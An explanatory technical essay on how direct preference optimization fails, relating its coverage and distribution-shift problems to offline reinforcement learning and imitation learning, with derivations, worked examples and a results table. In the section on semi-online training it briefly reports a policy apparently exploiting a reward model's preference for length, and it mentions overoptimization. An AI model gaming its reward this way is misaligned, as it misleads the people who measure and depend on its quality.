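# Failures of direct preference optimization that offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning had seen before

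## What is direct preference optimization, and what did it take from reinforcement learning?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and DPO then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to align ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO does both jobs with one loss function on the comparisons, and training looks much like ordinary classification. The method spread quickly, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues,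 2025) sorts its variants along four dimensions.

Researchers then reported four main ways in which DPO goes wrong. The trained model may write responses quite unlike those in the comparisons. Training may move probability to responses that nobody compared. The reward implied by the trained model can grow without limit. The probability of the preferred response also often falls during training. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, imitation learning and the statistics of paired comparison had described similar problems years earlier. Whether the problems are the same depends on their mechanisms, which start in the derivation of DPO.

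### Comparisons and rewards

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. That product, $\pi(y|x)$, is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each action. DPO treats the entire response as one action.

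A comparison records which response won and nothing about the size of the win. To get numbers out of wins one needs an assumption about how judges choose, and RLHF and DPO both use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance of a win depends on the gap between two rewards:

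$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. No finite gap makes a win certain, so if one response wins every time in the data, a larger gap always fits better.

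In RLHF, engineers fit a reward model to the triples by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is the same as choosing the rewards that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Then they train the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and it grows as the policy puts probability where the reference model put little. The weight $\beta$ sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

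Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason already concerns the limits of fixed data, since a reward model fitted to one set of responses should be trusted less on responses unlike them.

Maximizing this objective requires reinforcement learning because the expectation is over the policy's own outputs. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples new responses from the policy throughout training, scores them, and updates the policy in small, clipped steps. PPO also needs a critic, which is another network that estimates values. Liu and colleagues list the extra computation and memory among PPO's drawbacks.

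### The derivation

DPO gets rid of the reward model and the sampling by solving the penalized objective on paper. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$, the normalizing constant, makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition into the objective and rearranging gives

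$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by an exponential function of that response's reward.

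This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length one hundred. The step that makes DPO work is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ remains, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels.

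A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each probability by $e^r$ gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. These sum to $Z = 2.793$, so the optimal policy has probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. We can try to recover the rewards by taking the log ratio of each optimal probability to its reference probability, which gives −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is too low by $\log Z$, or 1.03, but this offset cancels when we subtract one from another, so the difference between C and A is still 2.

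What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and to fit it by maximum likelihood, just as RLHF fits a reward model. The quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

is the implicit reward, and the implicit reward of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$ is the margin. The DPO loss is

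$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting the reward to this form loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same comparison probabilities and the same optimal policy, and each family of such equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The theorem establishes what the implicit reward can represent, but not which policy a training run will find. A run has finitely many pairs, and the loss constrains the policy only through the margins on those pairs.

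The gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters, is easier to read than the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\Big]$$

Training steps against this gradient, so the last factor pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The $\sigma$ factor in front is the pair's weight, which sets the strength of the push. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. A pair that the policy ranks correctly with a margin of 2 has weight 0.12, and one that it ranks wrongly by the same amount has weight 0.88. The reference model affects only this weight, not the direction of the push on a given pair.

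Small margins correspond to large changes in the odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, a margin of 2 means that the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, since training began. Spread over two hundred tokens, this is a change of only about 10% in the probability of each token.

### Offline reinforcement learning, imitation and maximum entropy

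Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for sequential decisions, in which an agent acts according to its policy, the environment responds, and the goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Ordinarily the agent can try an action and see what follows. In offline reinforcement learning it can't, and has only a fixed dataset of past actions and outcomes, recorded under another policy called the behaviour policy.

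A standard offline algorithm estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$, and then looks for the policy with the highest estimates. For actions that hardly appear in the data, these estimates are guesses. The algorithm therefore tends to favour actions whose value it has overestimated, and it gathers no new experience that could correct the errors. Some remedies keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, while others, known as pessimism, lower the estimated value of poorly supported actions. *COMBO* (2021) uses pessimism. It trains a model of the environment, generates imagined experience with it, and penalizes the values of state-action pairs outside the support of the data, with a theoretical guarantee of safe policy improvement. These ideas were well established by the time DPO appeared in May 2023. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement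 Learning* (2023), published the same month, presents COMBO as a way to prevent distributional shift. DPO is also offline, since it learns from recorded pairs and the model generates no new text during training.

Imitation learning uses data that contain an expert's demonstrations but no rewards. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in a given situation. Supervised fine-tuning on well-written responses, which usually precedes DPO, is behaviour cloning, and the resulting model normally serves as DPO's reference model. Another form of imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to recover the reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. DPO also infers a reward from human data, but it uses choices between two responses rather than demonstrations.

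Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes the objective. It rewards the policy's entropy (its randomness) as well as its return, with a weight $\alpha$, and the best policy then takes an exponential form:

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

Every action gets some probability, and better actions get more. DPO's optimal policy has a similar form, and the match is exact if the reference model is uniform over $N$ responses. The KL divergence then equals $\log N$ minus the entropy, so a KL penalty and an entropy bonus differ only by a constant. DPO's objective is the maximum-entropy one with a language model in place of the uniform distribution. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues combined the maximum-entropy idea with inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the expert's behaviour followed the exponential form and fitted a reward on that basis.

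### What the reference list contains

The 51 references in the December 2023 revision of *Direct Preference Optimization* show fairly well which of these ideas the method took, and from whom.

DPO took the most from weighted regression. In a 2007 paper on reward-weighted regression for robot control, Peters and Schaal trained a policy by supervised learning on actions already tried, giving more weight to actions that had earned more reward. Peng and colleagues refined this in 2019 as advantage-weighted regression, where the weight is an exponential function of the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average. Rafailov and colleagues cite both for the exponential form of the optimal policy, and in their statement of author contributions they credit Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. Weighted regression needs a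 reward to compute the weights, while DPO inverts the same formula to get the reward from the policy. Weighted regression also only raises the probability of the actions in its data, by varying amounts, while DPO has a term that lowers the probability of one response in each pair.

Rafailov and colleagues also cite a work from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference, which treats choosing good actions as probabilistic inference. They use it to explain why PPO can be unstable. The normalizing constant cancels out in DPO, but PPO needs an estimate of it, and a poor estimate makes the gradient noisy. Levine's framework is closely related to weighted regression, and Murphy covers advantage-weighted regression and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in the same chapter section, on reinforcement learning as inference.

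The DPO paper cites two papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues for its central, KL-penalized objective. The 2017 paper fine-tuned sequence models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original model. The 2020 paper trained dialogue systems by offline reinforcement learning on recorded conversations. Jaques and colleagues begin the 2020 paper by warning that offline learning tends to fail because the learner cannot explore and makes over-optimistic estimates of future reward. Their remedy combines a penalty on divergence from a pretrained language model, which DPO kept, with a rule that makes the estimates pessimistic, which DPO left out.

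Two other references are relevant to particular failures. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) work out when Bradley-Terry estimates exist and converge. The DPO paper cites only the reassuring part, that the estimates converge under suitable assumptions about the data. Welleck and colleagues (2019) introduced unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted text. The DPO experiments used it as a baseline.

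The DPO paper does not cite the work that a specialist in offline or imitation learning would probably have consulted first to learn what might go wrong. It omits the 2019 paper by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, which introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the error in values for unseen actions. It also omits the 2020 paper by Aviral Kumar and colleagues on conservative Q-learning, the best-known form of pessimism, and Ziebart's work on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

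Rafailov and colleagues leave two questions open in their closing discussion. One is how DPO policies generalize out of distribution, compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. The other is how overoptimization, a fall in true quality while the training objective keeps improving, appears in a method without a separate reward model. They had noticed a slight late decline in their own dialogue results and asked whether it was an example of overoptimization.

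The DPO paper reports one experiment on how well the method generalizes beyond its training data. Models trained to summarize Reddit posts summarized news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries. At their best settings, the DPO model won 36% of the time and the PPO model 26%. This is encouraging about new prompts. But the trouble in offline reinforcement learning comes mostly from new actions, which here are new responses to familiar prompts, and a test with new prompts gives little information about those.

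### Citation, ignorance and the three verdicts

At least four of the DPO paper's six authors had worked on offline reinforcement learning, so the gaps do not show that they were unaware of its literature. Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, the paper's first and last authors, were among *COMBO*'s authors, as was Aviral Kumar, who led the work on conservative Q-learning, the method COMBO extends. Finn and Stefano Ermon had worked on MOPO (2020), one of the earlier methods COMBO improves on. Eric Mitchell, Rafailov and Finn had published an offline method built on advantage weighting in 2021. Ermon had also co-written *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which starts from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

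It is harder to say why the papers went uncited. One plausible reason is that DPO has no learned $Q$ function, so a literature largely about errors in learned $Q$ functions may have seemed irrelevant. People also cite the work they build on, and the DPO paper built on weighted regression. A reference list is good evidence of which works a paper uses, but not of which works its authors had read.

For that reason, the labels "inherited", "rediscovered" and "new" describe what was published, not what researchers knew. The dividing date is 29 May 2023, when the first version of the DPO paper appeared. A DPO failure is inherited if its mechanism was published before that date and the later paper that reports the failure cites the earlier work. It is rediscovered if the mechanism had been published but the later paper does not build on it. It is new if a search finds no earlier account. "New" is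 the least certain label, since one overlooked paper can overturn it.

A DPO failure has the same mechanism as an older one only if the same feature of the data or the loss produces the same effect by the same steps, so that a proof or remedy from the older setting carries over with little more than a change of notation. A shared symptom is not enough, and neither is a shared term such as "distribution shift", which people use for several different things. If the effects are alike but some step in between differs, the two failures are only similar, and the DPO failure may still be new.

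Liu and colleagues class three other methods as concurrent with DPO. One of them, SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), widens the gap between the log-probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ up to a set limit and adds a separate term that keeps a known good response probable. DPO has neither the limit nor the extra term. A concurrent method shows that an idea was available at the time, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone had overlooked an established literature, which is what calling something "rediscovered" implies.

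## What goes wrong when the comparisons do not cover what the model writes?

DPO involves three distributions over responses. The first, $\mu$, produced the responses that people compared. The second is the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The third is the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, which starts equal to the reference model and moves away from it with every update.

In the simplest case, engineers sample both responses in each comparison from the model they are about to train, so $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ coincide. In practice, many teams download a public dataset whose responses came from other models. Either way, the policy soon differs from both $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO computes its loss only on responses from $\mu$, while users read only responses from $\pi_\theta$, and this difference is the distribution shift that causes trouble. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026)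 instead uses the term for changes in user groups, prompts and labels, and holds the candidate responses fixed.

### Compounding error and DAgger

Behaviour cloning trains a learner only on situations that the expert reached. Once the learner starts acting, its own actions determine which situations come next. If a driving program trained this way drifts toward the kerb, it encounters a view of the road that is in none of the demonstrations, because the expert never drifted.

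Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and that in the expert's situations the learner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. After its first mistake the learner may be somewhere unfamiliar, and it may go on making mistakes until the end. A first mistake at step $t$ can therefore spoil all the $T-t+1$ steps that remain, which gives an expected cost of up to

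$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

This is on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the total loss would be 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps, but it can reach about 5 when they compound. Text generation has the same structure if each token is an action and the text so far is the situation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to continue text that other writers began, but a deployed model has to continue its own text.

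DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011 in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, records the situations that the learner gets into when it acts. The expert then gives the right action for each one. The learner retrains on these examples together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. The worst-case total loss falls to the order of $u\varepsilon T$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. In a kart-racing game, the DAgger learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Extra laps by the expert did not help the cloned learner, because they contained no examples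 of recovering from a mistake.

For years, the standard argument against plain cloning was that its error can grow quadratically in $T$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the log loss can avoid this. The log loss scores a learner by the log-probability it gives each whole demonstration, so a low loss limits the chance of leaving the expert's path anywhere in the sequence. If the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, then $n$ demonstrations reduce this chance to order $\log|\Pi|/n$, regardless of $T$. Leaving the path adds at most $T$ to the error, so the total error grows linearly in $T$. They also proved that online methods can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies.

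Language models already train with the log loss, so the result is encouraging for supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't extend to DPO. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, not on how large they are, so a small loss doesn't limit how often the model writes responses outside the data.

### Coverage

Offline reinforcement learning has a number for this kind of mismatch. The coverage of a policy $\pi$ by a data distribution $\mu$ is the largest ratio between their probabilities,

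$$C(\pi,\mu) = \max_{x,y}\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

over all prompts that occur and all responses to them. A small value means good coverage. The ratio is useful because it converts an error measured on the data into a limit on the error that the policy will meet. If $e(x,y)$ is the error in an estimated reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(x,y)^2\big] \;\le\; C(\pi,\mu)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e(x,y)^2\big]$$

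Suppose the data contain responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the trained policy writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios of the policy's probabilities to the data's are 0.33, 0.77 and 50, so the coverage is 50. If the estimated reward is right for A and B but wrong by 2 for C, the mean squared error is only 0.04 on the data but 2 on the policy's own responses, fifty times as much. If C never appeared in the data, the ratio would be infinite and the error on the data would give no information about C.

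That calculation is for one policy, but global coverage requires a single finite limit that holds for every policy. Song and colleagues trace this condition to Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 work on reinforcement learning. In the example, one possible policy always writes C, so the limit must be at least 1/0.01, or 100. For a language model, the requirement is unreasonably strong. Among the $10^{470}$ or so responses of length 100, at least one has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, so the limit must be at least $10^{470}$.

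### The coverage that DPO needs

Rafailov and colleagues saw part of the problem. In two of the three tasks in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the reference model had not written the responses being compared. The summarization pairs came from a similar fine-tuned model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large unidentified model. For dialogue they therefore fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred responses to serve as the reference model. They recommend this step whenever the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, to "mitigate the distribution shift" between that model and the reference model. This step brings $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ closer to $\mu$, or at least to the preferred half of $\mu$, but it doesn't affect how far the policy then moves during training.

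*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mismatch between the data distribution $\mu$ and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can harm training in two ways. If the reference model writes responses that the data lack, the loss is flat there and provides no gradient. If the data contain a good response to which the reference model gives zero probability, the trained model gives it zero probability too. Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the probability in the second case is very small rather than zero.

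Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study DPO when $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical. They generously assume that DPO's implicit reward, up to a normalizing term for each prompt, matches the true reward on the data with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. They prove that even in this case, without global coverage, some policy satisfies the assumption but scores minus infinity on the objective that DPO is supposed to maximize. J. Andrew Bagnell, one of the paper's five authors, also worked on the 2010 bound and on DAgger.

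The proof uses only three responses. The reference model writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and let the implicit reward be too low by only 0.01 on both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Because the policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, both probabilities are $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, times what they should be. They now sum to 0.905, so the remaining 9.5% must go to $y_3$. The reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite.

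For a positive result, let $J(\pi)$ be the penalized objective and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ the global coverage limit. Song and colleagues show that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so it never exceeds $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and may be far smaller. RLHF gets the better constant because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy that RLHF finds must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its reward can exceed the reference model's by at most $2R'$, so its penalty is at most $2R'$ and its KL divergence is at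 most $2R'/\beta$. This argument doesn't carry over to DPO, because DPO never samples from the policy.

The theorem is weaker evidence against DPO than "minus infinity" suggests. It proves that a bad policy is compatible with good training results, but not that gradient descent finds one. The infinity comes entirely from the KL term. If true rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving 9.5% of the probability to $y_3$ lowers the expected reward by at most $0.19R$. Song and colleagues also assume that RLHF's reward model gives bounded scores, but they make no comparable assumption for DPO. They acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same example if the score for $y_3$ could be unbounded, and they justify the assumption by noting that engineers routinely clip or normalize rewards. Even with this assumption, the guarantee for RLHF may be loose. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence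 can reach 20, and a response that the policy writes half the time could be some $10^{17}$ times as likely as under the reference model.

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. When Pythia models summarized Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 42.2% to 46.4% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. It also lowered the larger model's KL divergence from 69 to 49. Sampling from the policy thus helps even without new judgments, though PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

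The upper bound for DPO follows from the standard argument in offline reinforcement learning, with the implicit reward replacing the learned value. Poor coverage therefore harms DPO by the same mechanism, and since Song and colleagues build on the older work, the failure counts as inherited. Their counterexample has one extra step specific to DPO's loss, in which leftover probability must go to a response that was never compared.

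### Online against offline training

An obvious remedy is on-policy, or online, training: keep sampling new pairs from the current policy and have a judge compare them. This has a clear advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the environment returns the true reward for whatever the learner tries. In preference training, the judge is usually a model fitted to the original comparisons. Online training then adds no new human information, and it isn't clear in advance that it should help.

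Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) raise this doubt and test it in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose squared loss pulls the gap between the two log ratios toward a fixed target. Their online and offline versions had the same loss and differed in where the responses came from. They used a separate "golden" preference model to compare the results with a fixed baseline. Because a policy can often gain quality by moving further from its starting point, they compared the two versions at equal KL divergence.

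On all four datasets (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations), quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training peaked higher every time, by a wide margin on summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. The setup slightly favored offline training, because Tang and colleagues pooled its results over a range of hyperparameters and did little tuning of the online version.

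They then tested five explanations for the gap, and none was convincing. Their experiments gave little support to the ideas that the offline data was less diverse than the online policy's output or that its absolute quality was too low. Policies trained offline were better than the online policies at telling good responses from bad ones, yet still wrote worse responses, so poor discrimination didn't explain the gap either. The gap also persisted with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses, and with larger models. Using offline data that resembled the starting policy's own output did help.

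Tang and colleagues found that a wider variety of responses did not rescue offline training. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who attribute the gap to coverage, but I think the conflict is mostly about what "coverage" means. Formally, coverage is a ratio between the policy's probabilities and the data's, and a varied dataset can still contain little of what the current policy writes. Data close to the starting policy keep that ratio low, at least early in training. The experiments are still evidence that a bigger and more varied dataset is not enough.

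This also had a precedent in offline reinforcement learning. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained two copies of an agent on the same stream of experience but let only one choose the actions. The passive copy did much worse. Tang and colleagues cite this work, and Will Dabney is an author of both papers.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of sampling from the current policy and of using a "negative gradient", which lowers the probability of bad responses. PPO does both, DPO uses only the negative gradient, and supervised training on preferred responses does neither. The experiments varied how likely the best responses were under the reference model, using small bandit problems (one choice, one reward), synthetic language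 tasks and full-scale training on the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback datasets. Both techniques helped, and their benefits were largest and complementary when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. When the reference model already favoured good responses, supervised training on fixed data could be enough.

Four of the six DPO authors also worked on this study, as did Aviral Kumar, who worked on conservative Q-learning. They classify RLHF with a learned reward model as offline model-based reinforcement learning, and cite earlier methods of that family, which includes COMBO. In preference training, though, the reward is the only part of the environment to model, because a response ends the episode. On this view, DPO corresponds to the model-free methods, which learn directly from the recorded data. The original DPO paper did not make this connection, but it was in print by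 April 2024.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later measured how much online sampling is necessary, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and is offline DPO when $s = \infty$, because the starting model then writes all the responses before training begins. For chat prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to form a pair. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. They also ran group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against the average of a group.

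| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, both judged by versions of GPT-4, test how well a model follows instructions. In every column, offline DPO improved the model about half as much as online DPO did. This is a cleaner test of the policy's own drift than the earlier comparisons, because even the offline responses came from the starting model and the judge was the same throughout. A mismatch between old data and the reference model therefore cannot explain the result. However, some runs also updated the reference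 model when they refreshed the generator, which complicates the comparison.

More surprisingly, a semi-online model that learned from responses up to 100 updates old ($s = 100$) did as well on mathematics as one that learned only from fresh responses. Slightly stale data seem to do no harm if they are replaced before the policy has moved far. On chat prompts, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable. Responses to these prompts also grew longer, and they suspect that the policy was exploiting the reward model's preference for length, although AlpacaEval's win rates adjust for length.

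Training in repeated rounds can also cause problems. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which each round's policy supplies the responses, and perhaps the reference model, for the next round. If preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), aggressive updates can make the policy oscillate forever. If the responses have a clear ranking, the policy can collapse onto the top one.

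Their formula for IPO shows how the collapse can happen. If judges prefer one response to another 60% of the time and the KL weight is 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $e^{(0.6-0.5)/0.1}$, or about 2.7. If the new policy then becomes the reference model, the next round multiplies the odds by 2.7 again. After ten rounds the odds have grown by a factor of 22,000, though judges still prefer that response only 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues derive conditions under which the loop is stable and find similar dynamics for DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw their models' output become much less random during online training on mathematics.

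### Does online DPO repeat DAgger's remedy?

Online DPO and DAgger share a basic loop in which the learner produces data, receives feedback on it, and trains again. In semi-online DPO, as in DAgger, the learner also acts for a while before each update. Online DPO and DAgger differ in the kind of feedback the learner receives.

DAgger's expert gives the right action, which may be one the learner would never have tried, whereas a judge only picks the better of two responses the model has already written. Suppose a model gives the right kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts. An expert supplies it the first time it is asked. With two responses per prompt, a judge sees it in about one in 5,000 pairs and otherwise ranks one wrong answer above another. This can still work, because the ranking may gradually move the policy toward better answers, and Tajwar and colleagues found the largest benefits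 from online sampling in such cases. But it requires that the model can reach the right kind of answer through small improvements, which DAgger doesn't require.

A learned judge is also less reliable than an expert. DAgger assumes that the expert's action is right in every situation the learner reaches. A reward model is trained on its own data, often the original comparisons, and its errors may grow as the policy moves away from that data. Online DPO with such a judge therefore shifts part of the coverage problem from the policy to the judge. A program that checks answers against a key avoids this problem, so the mathematics experiments come closest to DAgger. But the program can mark an answer wrong without showing how to correct it.

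Online DPO resembles DAgger's remedy, but these differences mean that the proof of DAgger's guarantee does not apply to it. The proof treats each round as supervised learning with a known correct action, and online DPO has no correct action to learn from. Chen and colleagues' oscillating policies show that the guarantee can't be assumed to hold for online DPO.

The underlying failures are also only similar. Errors compound when one mistake changes the next situation. DPO treats a whole response as a single action, and the prompts don't depend on the policy, so errors don't compound from one action to the next. They can still compound across the tokens within a response, as in any language model trained on fixed text. *Direct Preference Optimization* cites neither the 2010 bound nor DAgger, but the coverage problem is the closer precedent for the failure of whole responses.

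## Why can training raise the probability of responses that nobody compared?

In the counterexample by Song and colleagues, a reward error of only 0.01 put 9.5% of the probability on a response outside the data. Even with no error, DPO can put far more probability on an unseen response, one that appears in no comparison. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so it sets no target for the probability of an unseen response.

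### One pair and three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and people have compared only two of them. The table shows the reference model and two policies that DPO training could produce.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss ($\beta = 1$) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
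| Policy B | 0.0396 | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.010 | 1.41 |

Both policies make the preferred response 99 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same margin, $\beta\log 99$, and the same loss for any $\beta$. Yet policy A gives the preferred response about 80% of the time, while policy B gives the unseen response 96% of the time.

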